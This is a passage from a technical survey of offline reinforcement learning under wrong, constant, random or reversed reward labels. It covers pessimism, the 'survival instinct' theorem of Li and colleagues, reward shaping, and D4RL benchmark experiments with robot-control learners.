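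At β = 0, ATAC ignores the recorded transitions as well as the rewards, and again resembles behaviour cloning. When the labels are zero but β is above zero, the critic still has to satisfy f(s, a) = γf(s′, π) on the recorded steps. If a policy never leaves the data, applying this equation repeatedly along its path forces its values to zero, so it ties with the behaviour policy. If the policy does leave, the critic can assign low values outside the data and carry them back to earlier steps. Unlike behaviour cloning, ATAC can therefore distinguish recorded actions that lead out of the data from those that don't.

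DT receives a return-to-go of 0 at every step. That input carries no information, so DT becomes BC with a memory of recent steps. The user must also request a return of 0, since no other value occurred in training. Li and colleagues kept the requested return consistent with the training data by taking it from a random trajectory among the top 10%, as scored by the wrong labels.

### Labels drawn at random

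A label drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. A critic fitted by least squares estimates the mean of its targets. If the data contain the same state and action n times with independent labels, the average label differs from 0.5 by about 0.29/√n, or 0.03 for n = 100. With enough data, the critic therefore learns what it would have learned from a constant label of 0.5.

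Robot data rarely contain the same state twice, so any averaging of labels has to come from the network's tendency to give similar outputs for similar inputs. A network that memorises individual labels averages very little. More passes over the dataset don't help, because the stored labels stay the same.

Any remaining noise does more damage when a learner takes a maximum. If a state has ten actions, each recorded once and with an expected label of 0.5, the highest label will be 0.91 on average. With 100 recordings of each action, the highest average label is only about 0.54. IQL, which uses a high expectile instead, has a milder form of this upward bias.

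The simplest form of AWR is more sensitive to label noise because it exponentiates the return of a single recording. With γ = 0.99, the noise in the return of a long recording has a standard deviation of about 2. At a temperature of 1, a return one standard deviation above the mean gets a weight of nearly 8, and a return one standard deviation below gets 0.13. The noise favours no particular action on average, but the policy mostly imitates the few recordings that happened to get high labels. If the noise is roughly normal, precision falls as much as if only 1.5% of the recordings had been kept. Peng and colleagues reduce the problem by capping the weights and by blending recorded returns with earlier value estimates.

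Even perfect averaging leaves a label of 0.5 on every step, and a positive constant is not always neutral.

### The same number added to every label

If episodes never end, adding c to every label adds

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

to every return. For c = 1 and γ = 0.99 this is 100. Every policy gains the same amount, so their order stays the same. *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) includes a short proof that the optimal policy does not change, based on a Bellman equation in which every step has a next step.

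An episode that ends after n steps gains only c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which depends on its length. Suppose one robot succeeds at step 50, ending its episode, while another fails forever. At −1 per step and γ = 0.99, success is worth about −39.5 and endless failure −100, so success ranks higher. At +1 per step, success is worth about 39.5 and endless failure 100, so an exact learner would choose to fail.

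A small shift is enough to cause this reversal. Suppose the original label is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and someone adds a constant c to the label at every step. Success at step n then returns γⁿ⁻¹ + c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), while endless failure returns c/(1 − γ). Failure ranks higher when c exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, about 0.0101 for γ = 0.99, whenever the success comes.

The effects of positive and negative labels swap when failure ends the episode. In the simulated *hopper* task, a one-legged robot has to move forward as fast as it can, and the episode stops if it falls. A label of +1 per step rewards the robot for staying upright, while −1 per step rewards it for falling early. The true reward, as given by Li and colleagues, includes the same bonus of 1 for each step upright, plus the robot's forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort.

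A constant label can carry information through the lengths of the recordings. Shin and colleagues note that AWR gives more weight to longer recordings if the constant is positive and to shorter ones if it is negative. Suppose two recordings start in the same state and end after 50 and 100 steps. With a label of +1, their discounted returns are 39.5 and 63.4, so at a temperature of 10 the longer one gets about 11 times the weight. With −1, the shorter one gets about 11 times the weight, and with 0 the weights are equal. In DT, a label of +1 makes the return-to-go equal to the number of steps left, so asking for a high return amounts to asking for a long episode. Random labels between 0 and 1 have nearly the same effect, since their sum is about half the number of steps.

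Developers sometimes choose the offset deliberately. Kostrikov and colleagues subtracted 1 from every label in their maze data, as the dataset's creators suggest. For Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues rescaled and shifted the true reward from between 0 and 10 to between −1 and 0, and ended each episode when the robot reached its goal. With the original positive rewards, reaching the goal could have been worth less than carrying on, because it ended the episode early.

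In practice, offsets can matter even if no episode ends. In TD3+BC, for example, they change λ. Suppose two actions differ by 2 in Q-value and the average size of the Q-values is 10. Then λ is 0.25, and the difference contributes 0.5 to the actor's objective. Adding 1 to every label raises the average to 110, and the same difference contributes only 0.045. The imitation term stays the same, so the policy moves closer to BC.

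Offsets may also affect how a network treats actions missing from the data. A new network usually outputs values near zero. If a positive offset has raised the values of the recorded actions to around 100, an unseen action whose value is still near zero will rank below them, much as it would in a pessimistic learner. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) tested positive offsets on CQL with 10,000 recorded steps. Adding 1 worked better than adding 8 on one hopper dataset, while adding 50 worked better than adding 8 on a two-legged walker dataset. However, both robots' episodes end when they fall, so the offset also rewarded staying upright, and these results cannot separate the two effects.

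### Treating a stopped recording as the end of the task

If a learner mistakes a timeout for a terminal, the recording's length affects the values it computes even when the task has not ended. For example, if the label is −1 per step and an operator stops a hopeless attempt after 30 steps, the correct value from the start is −100, because the robot could have gone on failing. A learner that treats the last step as a terminal computes −26 instead, which is better than the −39.5 for succeeding at step 50. The error comes from the last recorded step, where the learner uses a target of −1 instead of −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100. It therefore values states in which operators tend to give up almost as highly as the goal.

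When every step is labelled +1, the same mistake lowers the value of the failed attempt from 100 to 26, which coincidentally makes success the higher-valued outcome again. When the label is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the mistaken target is 0, which is correct if the robot would never have succeeded and too low if it might have.

The opposite mistake is to treat a terminal state as a timeout, which makes the learner add the value of a state after the task has ended. Li and colleagues note that the D4RL datasets store only a placeholder as the next state after a terminal one, so a learner that ignores the terminal flag would add the value of a meaningless input.

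### Changes that keep the ranking of policies

One family of changes to the labels leaves the ranking of policies intact even though the added amount varies from step to step. It uses a *potential* Φ, which is any bounded function that assigns a number to each state, such as how close the cup is to the shelf. *Potential-based shaping* replaces each label with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When the learner adds up the discounted labels, the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Over n steps, what remains is

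new return = old return − Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ).

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. If episodes never end, the last term shrinks to zero, so policies keep their order. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this guarantee, which it credits to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), also holds if every episode ends in a state with zero potential. Otherwise the last term depends on where the episode ends and can change which policy is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) gives a related condition for more complicated shaping rewards, essentially that the leftover terms don't depend on the action.

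For instance, suppose Φ is 0 at the start and 20 anywhere at the shelf, with γ = 0.99. Placing the cup at step 10 earns a reward of 1, and its shaped return is about 19.0. Crashing into the shelf at step 2 also ends the episode and earns nothing, but its shaped return is 19.6 because the arm reaches the high potential sooner. Setting Φ to 0 at every terminal state restores the original returns of 0.91 and 0.

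A constant offset is a special case of shaping. If the potential Φ is −c/(1 − γ) in every state, the added term is c. The offset causes trouble when episodes end because this potential isn't zero at the terminals. Adding c/(1 − γ) instead of c on the last step fixes this. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the last step gets an extra 100, which makes up for the offsets that later steps would have received. Success at step 50 and endless failure then both gain 100 in discounted return.

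Reward shaping with zero potential at terminal states also leaves the exact AWR and IQL policies unchanged, because it subtracts the same Φ(s) from both terms of the difference in the exponent. The TD3+BC policy can still change, because λ depends on the size of the Q-values. Li and colleagues give shaped rewards as one example of wrong labels that are harmless on any dataset.

### Reversed labels

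Flipping the sign of every label turns the best policy for the labels into the worst one for the task. How far a learner goes in that direction depends on its regularisation. In symbols, AWR's exact solution is

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s, a)/T).

V(s) cancels because it is the same for every action in the state. For example, a state might have two actions, with the good one's Q-value 2 higher than the bad one's. At T = 1, correct labels multiply the odds of the good action by e², or about 7.4, and reversed labels divide them by 7.4. If the data split evenly between the two actions, the probability of the good one is 0.88 with correct labels and 0.12 with reversed labels. If 95% of the data show the good action, its odds start at 19 to 1, and reversing the labels reduces them to about 2.6 to 1, so the policy still chooses the good action 72% of the time.

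The idealised version of CQL gives a similar pattern. In a single decision with the same two actions, maximising J − αD moves the probability of the good action from b, its share in the data, to b + b(1 − b)/α if the labels are correct and to b − b(1 − b)/α if they are reversed.

| Share of good action in the data (the BC policy) | AWR, correct labels | AWR, reversed labels | CQL, correct labels | CQL, reversed labels |
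|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The table uses T = 1 for AWR and α = 1 for CQL. These settings are not equivalent, so the useful comparisons are within each column. Regularisation limits the harm from reversed labels, but how much depends on the data. The more the data favour the good action, the less harm a reversal can cause, and if they contain only the good action, it has no effect. The same limit applies to how much correct labels can help. A lower temperature loosens the limit. At T = 0.5, the 0.72 in the table falls to 0.26.

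TD3+BC limits how far the policy's action can move from the recorded one, instead of changing how often each action is chosen. If the critic's slope would move the policy's output 0.1 above the recorded action, reversing that slope moves it 0.1 below. Whether this matters depends on the task; for example, a gripper that closes slightly too little may drop a cup.

Small losses at each step can also add up. Suppose a task takes ten decisions like the one above, 95% of the data show the good action each time, and the robot must get all ten right. BC then succeeds about 60% of the time, AWR with correct labels about 93%, and AWR with reversed labels less than 4%.

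Reversing the labels also changes IQL's value function, which then estimates returns as if later steps will mostly follow the worse of the recorded actions. For two equally common actions worth 0.2 and 0.8, the 0.9 expectile changes from 0.74 to −0.26, which corresponds to a true value of 0.26. DT has no penalty for departing from the data, but if the user asks for a high reversed return, it imitates the recordings with the lowest true return.

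Reversal also flips the sign of any offset in the labels. In the Meta-World data of Li and colleagues, the true reward is between −1 and 0, so the reversed reward is between 0 and 1, and a failed attempt that runs to the 500-step limit generally collects more reward than a quick success. In hopper, the reversed reward is negative on most steps, and falling would stop the negative rewards.

Cheng and colleagues' theorem guarantees that ATAC matches or beats the behaviour policy on the recorded reward. If that reward is the exact negative of the true one, the theorem implies that the learned policy does no better than the behaviour policy on the real task. Yet Li and colleagues found that ATAC trained on negated labels often did better than the behaviour policy in hopper, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed. The assumption that the data are a fair sample of everything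 the behaviour policy does clearly failed, because Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot falls before training on wrong labels. The data therefore no longer showed that falling ends the penalties.

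## The proof that staying inside the data can replace a correct reward

The missing falls matter because a pessimistic learner assumes the worst about what the data doesn't show. If recordings of bad behaviour stop early, it has no evidence about what comes next, so it assumes the worst whatever the labels were. Li and colleagues used this idea to prove that, under certain conditions, a pessimistic learner that maximises a wrong reward still ends up close to the best policy for the true one.

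### A grid with lava and a key

The paper's smallest example is an agent on a 5 × 5 grid that can step forward, turn left or turn right. It has 20 steps to reach a key. Walls block its way, but it can walk through lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, 0 for staying at the key and −0.01 for every other step. The best possible return is 0.92.

The dataset has 500 episodes: 100 identical copies of the best route and 400 identical copies of a route into the lava. Li and colleagues ended an episode when the agent touched lava. The successful episodes run for all 20 steps, with the agent staying at the key once it gets there. An episode would also have ended if the agent had not reached the key after 19 steps, so only successful episodes can last all 20.

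The learner is pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), which fills in a table of values backwards from the last step. If the data contain no action from a state at a given time, PEVI gives that state a floor value, V_min, which is lower than any return the labels allow. It also subtracts a penalty of β/√n from the value of an action recorded n times, but this grid is deterministic, so the penalty isn't needed.

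If every label is zero and β is 0, V_min is −1. The route to the key is worth 0. The route into the lava is worth −1 because it ends in a state from which no recording continues, so PEVI chooses the key. With flipped labels, the reward is 1 for reaching the lava and −1 for reaching the key. The key route now totals −0.92. V_min drops to −2, so the lava route totals 1 − 2 = −1, plus 0.01 for each step on the way. This is still lower than the key route's total if fewer than eight steps come before the lava. A larger β lowers V_min further and widens the gap.

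PEVI reached the best return of 0.92 with the true, zero, random and flipped labels. BC scored −1.19 every time, the return for touching lava once and taking 19 other steps. It took the most common action in each state, and four out of five recordings head for the lava.

### The constrained problem

The general theory starts from the same two ingredients, a wrong label r̂ and a data distribution μ. Let the cost c(s, a) be 1 if μ(s, a) = 0, meaning that the data can never contain that state and action, and 0 otherwise. Write V_r̂(π) for the expected return of policy π under the wrong labels and V_c(π) for its expected discounted cost. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves

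maximise V_r̂(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0.

The cost is never negative, so the constraint forbids the policy from ever leaving the data support. The paper calls this long-term incentive to stay in the support the "survival instinct." Single-policy concentrability guarantees that the optimal policy meets the constraint.

Because of discounting, a policy that leaves the data late has a lower V_c than one that leaves early. If it leaves at step t and never returns, V_c = γᵗ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, V_c is about 82 for leaving at step 20 and 13 for leaving at step 200.

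### How pessimism enforces the constraint

This constraint follows from a property of the learner called *admissibility*, so it doesn't have to be written in explicitly. A learner is R-admissible if, with high probability, its policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover, and does so under every reward function that agrees with the labels on the data and takes any values between −R and 1 elsewhere. The shortfall has to vanish as the dataset grows. A larger R means a more pessimistic learner, since it has to guard against worse rewards outside the data.

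One of these reward functions is r̂ − λc, the label minus a penalty of λ for each step outside the data. The best policy that never leaves the data incurs no penalty, so its score under this reward is its labelled return. By admissibility, the learned policy must score almost as much. Penalties can only lower its score, so its labelled return must also be almost as high. If λ is large enough, the policy cannot spend much time outside the data, because the penalties would outweigh any extra labelled reward it gained there.

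The size of the penalty needed to keep a policy inside the data depends on how much labelled return the policy could gain by leaving. Let κ(δ) be the extra labelled return that a policy could gain if allowed a V_c of up to δ, and let K be an upper bound on κ. The proof requires a learner with R = K/δ + 2. Its policy then has a V_c of at most δ + κ(δ), plus a term that vanishes with more data. Covering infinitely many reward functions adds no statistical error, because they all agree on the data, which is the only place where sampling error arises.

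When outcomes are random, the penalty λ for each step outside the data may need to be very large. For tasks with a fixed number of steps H, Li and colleagues state that a penalty of 2H + 1 is enough, but their argument assumes that any policy that can leave the data spends at least one step outside it on average, which is true in a deterministic world. Suppose instead that a grasp raises the labelled return by 10 but leads to one step outside the data in 1% of attempts. The average penalty is only 0.01λ, so the grasp remains worthwhile until λ exceeds 1,000. With H = 20, the stated penalty would be 41. Some finite penalty still suffices in a problem with finitely many states, so the main idea holds, but randomness affects how much pessimism the learner needs.

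### Two paths and the price of leaving

A simple choice shows how pessimism competes with wrong labels. Path A stays in the data for ever, with a label of 0 at every step. Path B has a wrong label of +1 at every step, but its recordings stop after T steps, and the learner charges R for each step after that. Path A is worth 0, and path B is worth

(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − R · γᵀ/(1 − γ).

Path A therefore wins if R is greater than 1/γᵀ − 1.

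| Steps before path B's recordings stop | R needed with γ = 0.99 | R needed with γ = 0.998 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 0.22 |
| 200 | 6.46 | 0.49 |
| 500 | 151 | 1.72 |

A small penalty for running out of data is enough when the bad trajectories are short. When they last 200 steps, the learner collects most of the false reward before the data ends, and discounting also shrinks the penalty.

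The experiments limited the penalty. The ATAC and PSPI code keeps training targets from falling below the value of a reward of −2 at every step forever, or of twice the worst label if some label is below −1. For labels between −1 and 1, R is therefore at most 2. With γ = 0.99, path A can then win only if path B's recordings stop within 109 steps. For the robot-arm tasks of Meta-World, Li and colleagues used γ = 0.998, which raises the limit to 549 steps. Failed attempts in those data stop after 500 steps, so even a false reward of 1 at every step would not quite make failure worthwhile, though it would have done so easily with γ = 0.99.

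The theorem requires R = K/δ + 2. If every label is zero, no policy gains anything by leaving the data, so K is 0 and R = 2 is enough. For random or flipped labels, K is generally positive, so the theorem requires more pessimism than the floor in the code allowed.

### Why behaviour cloning lacks the incentive

Each step of the lava route is a recorded action in a recorded state, and BC's objective does not depend on whether the recording continues afterwards, so BC has no reason to avoid any of these steps. PEVI learns to avoid the route because it passes the floor value at the route's end back, one step at a time, to the point where the two routes split. Li and colleagues note that BC can also stay within the data, but only under a stronger condition, such as complete recordings without interventions or timeouts.

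A common explanation for BC's failures is that small errors accumulate over a long episode. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that this need not happen. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, it proves that the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, satisfies

distance² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ. The two distributions are those of whole episodes under the cloned policy and under the expert, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the episode does not appear. But even a perfect copy of the behaviour in the grid would walk into the lava 80% of the time. BC has no way to prefer the recordings that last.

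### When staying in the data is good enough

A policy that stays within the data can still perform badly. *Positive data bias* formalizes the condition that staying within the data implies performing well. A data distribution is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of wrong rewards if, for every reward in the set, every approximate solution of the constrained problem has a true return within about ε of the best possible. If ε is 0, the bias is infinite.

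Li and colleagues give three sources of positive bias. One is a reward that ranks policies correctly, such as the true reward after potential-based shaping. If the labels differ from a shaped true reward by at most ε₁ on the data, the loss is at most 2ε₁/(1 − γ). With errors of up to 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2 points of return out of a maximum of 100.

Data from an optimal policy also produce this bias. A learner can stay within such data only by acting as that policy does, so the bias is infinite for any reward labels between −1 and 1. This supports a conjecture by Shin and colleagues that offline learners ignore rewards on expert data because they behave like imitators. Data from a nearly optimal expert also work, provided the expert is deterministic.

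The third source is *length bias*, which means that longer recorded trajectories are closer to optimal. More precisely, any policy that spends little time outside the data must have a nearly optimal true return. This can hold even if the people or programs that produced the data did the task poorly, as in the grid. Li, Misra and colleagues point out on the paper's website, *Survival Instinct in Offline RL*, that data collectors often stop a robot that is clearly getting nowhere because their time is limited.

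Positive bias is different from good demonstrations. Suppose an expert takes the right action 99% of the time and a terrible one 1% of the time. BC does fairly well on these data. But the constraint depends only on whether μ is zero, so it allows the terrible action. With enough data, a learner with flipped labels will choose that action. Methods such as AWR, which weight the recorded actions, would still mostly choose the right one. Ignoring frequency also allows PEVI to reject a route that makes up 80% of its data.

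The paper offers simple tests for length bias, but they are either demanding or incomplete. One test is whether every recorded step has nearly the maximum true reward, and another is whether every recorded action is nearly optimal. Li and colleagues say that the hopper and two-legged walker data pass these tests, except for the datasets that mix many policies. This can be only loosely true of the data from random actions, because a hopper that stays upright without moving forward survives but misses the part of the reward that depends on speed.

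For tasks of fixed length, they propose that it is enough for every full-length recording to have a nearly optimal return. This can fail when a learner joins parts of different recordings. Suppose an operator stops recording whenever the arm scrapes the table on its way to a cup, so all the full-length recordings are clean. After a scrape, the arm is in the same position as after a clean approach. A learner whose labels favour scraping can therefore scrape the table and then follow a clean recording to the end without leaving the data. Stopping the recording deters a mistake only if the mistake leads somewhere the good recordings do not go, such as the lava in the grid.

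How a recording ends also matters, because a terminal acts like a state that the agent can occupy forever. This is helpful at a goal and harmful after a fall. If the data marked falls as terminals, falling over would count as staying in the data. Li and colleagues therefore removed the falls from the hopper and walker data. They also added terminals for success in Meta-World, where successes and failures would otherwise all have lasted 500 steps and the data would generally have had no positive bias.

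### The theorem and its two corollaries

The theorem combines the two parts. Assume that the labels lie between −1 and 1, that some policy can stay in the data, that the data are 1/ε-positively biased for the labels in question, and that the learner is (K/δ + 2)-admissible. Some technical conditions rule out cases in which a tiny violation of the constraint brings a large gain. With high probability, the learned policy then satisfies

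best true return − its true return ≤ ε + O(ι), where ι = δ + κ(δ) + a term that vanishes with more data.

The proof is short once the survival instinct is in place. Pessimism makes the learned policy an approximate solution of the constrained problem, and positive bias means that every such solution has a good true return. A separate bound limits how often the policy leaves the data:

(1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · P(the policy has left the data by step t) ≤ ι.

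This is a weighted average over time, with most of the weight on early steps. With γ = 0.99, a policy that always leaves the data at step 300 has an average of only 0.049. The version for fixed-length tasks is easier to interpret, since it bounds the probability of leaving at any point in the episode.

The first corollary is that offline RL can learn a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. Li and colleagues call this "doubly robust", a term borrowed from research on estimating the value of a policy. The two conditions overlap, because the paper includes a correct reward among its examples of positive bias. Both also rely on the data covering the optimal policy. Li and colleagues warn that data can be biased against what the user wants, and then even correct labels would not produce the right behaviour.

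The second corollary is that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within those states, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability. The behaviour policy does not have to be safe, since an operator can stop it just before an accident or delete the unsafe states from the data later. Experiments on safety benchmarks test this corollary separately.

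### How much the positive-bias assumption does

A dataset is positively biased if every policy that a pessimistic learner might return from it is good, so the definition comes close to assuming the result. The substantial part of the theorem is therefore the survival instinct, the learner's tendency to stay inside the data, which holds whether or not the data are helpful.

A user also cannot check the assumption without knowing the true reward. Li and colleagues suggest training a learner on zero, random and flipped labels, measuring the three true returns, and calculating

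estimated bias = J⋆ / (J⋆ − the lowest of the three returns),

where J⋆ is an estimate of the best possible return. If J⋆ is 100 and the lowest return is 80, the estimate is 5. If the lowest return is 95, it is 20. Someone who lacks a correct reward cannot do this, except perhaps by having people judge the trained policies. The estimate also depends on the learner and covers only three of the infinitely many possible wrong rewards. A fourth could do much worse. The paper leaves to future work how to measure the bias without training a policy first.

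The calculation is more useful to benchmark designers, because they usually have the true reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which uses IQL to judge learned reward models, takes a similar approach, reporting for every task one score with the true reward and another with all rewards set to zero. According to the paper, the reward has little effect on offline learners when the data consist only of expert demonstrations, so a good score on such data is weak evidence that the reward model is good.

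In some datasets, the recorded behaviour can partly make up for wrong reward labels. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained a method called PAINT on patients' preferences and replaced a growing share of the labels with their negatives. Performance fell significantly only when every label was wrong. The paper suggests that pessimism may explain this, since the demonstrations already pursued good glucose control. Averaging could explain it while most labels are correct, but once more than half are flipped, the average label has the wrong sign, so something else must have helped. The drop at 100% suggests that the data was not biased enough to make the reward irrelevant.

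### Which learners the proofs cover

Li and colleagues show or argue that nine algorithms are admissible. Besides ATAC and PSPI, the nine include VI-LCB, which lowers its value estimates where data are scarce, as PEVI does. PPI and PQI ignore actions that are rare in the data. The other four learn a model of the environment. ARMOR and CPPO plan for the worst model that fits the data, while MOReL and MOPO penalise uncertain parts of the model.

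The proofs apply to problems with a finite number of states and actions, where the learner can keep a separate value for each. They do not cover the neural networks used in the experiments. Some also apply to modified algorithms. For example, MOReL and MOPO originally assume a known reward, but the paper analyses versions that learn it. It only outlines a proof for MOPO.

The proof for ATAC has a more serious limit: it assumes that the data represent complete runs of the behaviour policy. ATAC compares a policy with the behaviour policy one step at a time, and these comparisons add up to the difference in return only under that assumption. In such data, every recorded action leads to a state from which some recording continues, so even BC would never leave the data. Recordings that stop at the lava, or just before a fall, violate the assumption. ATAC's results on those datasets may still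 come from the survival instinct, but its admissibility proof does not establish that. The proof for PSPI does not assume complete runs.

PPI and PQI, as Li and colleagues write them, have a problem with negative labels. Their filter multiplies the value of a rare action by zero, which is pessimistic only if the other values are positive. With a label of −1 at every step and γ = 0.99, staying in the data is worth −100, so an unseen action with a value of 0 looks best. The filter would have to give rare actions the lowest possible value instead.

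The paper does not prove this for IQL, CQL or DT, which it also tested, and there is reason to doubt it for IQL. Where a recording stops without a terminal state, IQL's target is r + γV(s′), but the data contain no action from s′ on which to train V. V(s′) could therefore be high or low, and IQL has no mechanism to lower it. When all reward labels are zero, IQL's exact solution is BC, which lacks the survival instinct. CQL does lower the values of unseen actions, so it may well have some of the incentive to stay inside the data, but the theorem does not show this.

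More pessimism also requires more data. In the bounds for ATAC and PSPI, the error grows in proportion to the range of values the critic may use and shrinks with the cube root of the amount of data, so doubling the pessimism takes eight times as much data for the same guarantee. For VI-LCB, whose error shrinks with the square root, it takes four times as much. These bounds are not meant to be tight, but they show why choosing an enormous R is not a solution.

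Finally, the theory assumes that the learner solves its optimisation problem, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation. Admissibility describes the policy the algorithm should find, but training may produce a different one. A deep network has to carry a low value back through hundreds of steps before it can affect an early decision, and an error at any step may weaken its effect.

### Later theory

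Some later work uses the survival instinct on purpose. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with learners that infer a reward from demonstrations, which usually requires solving many reinforcement learning problems. It adds pessimistic Q-values to keep each search near the demonstrations. In its example, the demonstrator always goes left, so the learner gives "right" a value of −1/(1 − γ), or −100 with γ = 0.99. This corresponds to R = 1 in the two-path example, which would offset a false reward of 1 per step for up to 69 steps.

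Another line of theory asks when a wrong reward is informative enough to improve on existing behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the wrong and true rewards have a correlation of ρ over the steps that a base policy visits. If the base policy is within ε of optimal, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, the new policy's shortfall is at most

ε − (G − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ.

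G is the new policy's gain on the wrong reward, again in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far its visits depart from the base policy's. With ρ = 0.8, G = 0.5 and χ² = 0.25, the new policy is guaranteed to be at least 0.25 better than the base policy's own bound. If χ² rises to 1, the guarantee is 0.125 worse than that bound. If the new policy leaves the base policy's support, χ² is infinite, so here too the policy has to stay where the data are.

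This result needs a positive correlation, so it does not cover labels that are constant or exactly reversed, but it does not require every policy that stays in the data to be good. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends it by maximising the worst-case return over all true rewards with a given correlation to the labels. Admissibility also involves a worst case over many rewards, but those all agree with the labels on the data. The newer method allows the labels to be wrong, provided the user can specify how strongly they correlate with the true reward.

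Surviving can also conflict with the task. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can press an emergency stop while a robot's existing policy is being improved. When training treated each stop as a terminal state, the robot learned to avoid interventions above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the added reward was always zero. Ending the episode forfeits everything the policy could have earned later, and this loss outweighed the incentive to stay close to the original policy. The paper fixes this by treating the stop as a timeout.

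## Experiments that replace every reward in the dataset

Since the proofs do not cover learners built on neural networks, only experiments can show how those learners behave. The direct test is to overwrite every reward label in a standard dataset, train as usual, and score the policy in a simulator with the true reward. Shin and colleagues did this while looking for datasets on which to test learned reward models. Li and colleagues did it on a much larger scale to study how replacing the rewards affects learning.

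### Constant labels on D4RL

Both studies use D4RL. Its best-known datasets come from three simulated robots that should move forward as fast as possible: *hopper*, *halfcheetah* and the two-legged *walker2d*. Halfcheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, while hopper and walker2d episodes have the same limit but end early if the robot falls. Each robot has five datasets. The *random* dataset records an untrained policy, *medium* a partly trained one and *expert* a fully trained one. *Medium-replay* holds everything the partly trained policy did during training, so it mixes many levels of skill, and *medium-expert* combines the medium and expert recordings. D4RL also contains Maze2D, in which a ball has to move through a maze to a target, a simulated kitchen and simulated traffic.

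Shin and colleagues replaced every reward label with either zero or the dataset's average reward, and trained four learners three times each. The table gives the raw returns of AWR, the learner they used for their main results, so scores for different tasks aren't comparable.

| Dataset | True labels | Average label | Zero labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 0% |
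| hopper-medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 0% |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | 2.5% |
| halfcheetah-expert | 468 | 511 | 493 | 0% |
| Maze2D, U-shaped maze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 86.3% |

The last column is their measure of degradation,

loss = max(G − best, 0) / (G − worst),

where G is the return with true labels. *Best* and *worst* are the highest and lowest of three returns: the one with average labels, the one with zero labels, and one from a column headed "random". In the U-shaped maze the random column has 49.5, so the loss is (104.4 − 56.5)/(104.4 − 49.5), or 87%.

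The random column almost certainly gives the return of a policy that acts at random, not of one trained on random labels. The value is 18.3 for all five hopper datasets and −285.8 for all five halfcheetah datasets, whereas a trained policy's return would vary with its data. Li and colleagues describe the study as showing that AWR can learn well from random rewards, but the study doesn't seem to have tested this.

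The 87% is a share of the gap in return between the true-label policy and the worst uninformed policy. It is the part of that gap that the best uninformed policy fails to close, not a fall of 87% in return. An earlier workshop version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), divides by the size of G instead, which gives losses of 45.9% and 66.7% in the two mazes from the same returns. Both versions can miss a loss because they compare true labels with the better of the two constant labels. On hopper-expert, training with zero labels gave a return of 428, a quarter less than the 572 from true labels, but the measured loss is 0 because the average label gave 617. One kitchen dataset is listed with a loss of 16.7%, but the formula gives 0 because the average label beat the true labels there.

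If a learner does badly with true labels, it means little that replacing them doesn't lower its return. With true labels, AWR returned 468 on halfcheetah-expert, compared with 4,096 on halfcheetah-medium, whose recordings are much worse. Its result shows only that AWR, as run in these experiments, failed on halfcheetah-expert. BEAR, a learner that keeps its actions within what the data support, returned 11,329 on the same dataset with true labels, 11,269 with the average label and 10,628 with zeros, which is good evidence that labels hardly matter on expert data.

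In hopper, even a constant label is informative. AWR scored higher with the average label than with zeros on all five hopper datasets. Its score was 5% higher on medium-expert and more than four times as high on random (130 against 29). This fits the earlier calculation that a positive constant makes AWR favour longer recordings, which in hopper are those where the robot stayed up. In halfcheetah, where every recording has the same length, the average label did better on three datasets and worse on two. Each score comes from only three runs, so any single difference could be due to chance.

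The maze data come from one long run in which the ball travels to one random destination after another. The recorded behaviour doesn't favour the target, so a learner can identify it only from the reward labels. Most of the other learners also did worse in the mazes. BCQ, which chooses among actions that resemble the recorded ones, lost 60% of its return in the U-shaped maze and 73% in the medium one with the better constant, and CQL lost 45% and 68%. BEAR's result in the medium maze is uninformative because even with true labels it returned 18.6, less than the random policy's 44.8.

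### Zero, random and reversed labels

Li and colleagues trained ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and DT on all 15 D4RL datasets for hopper, walker2d and halfcheetah. They trained each method separately with the true rewards, all zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with the sign flipped. Including experiments on Meta-World and a safety benchmark, the study took about 16,300 training runs, 6,600 of which were only for choosing settings for D4RL and Meta-World. Each score below is an average over ten runs with 50 test episodes each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

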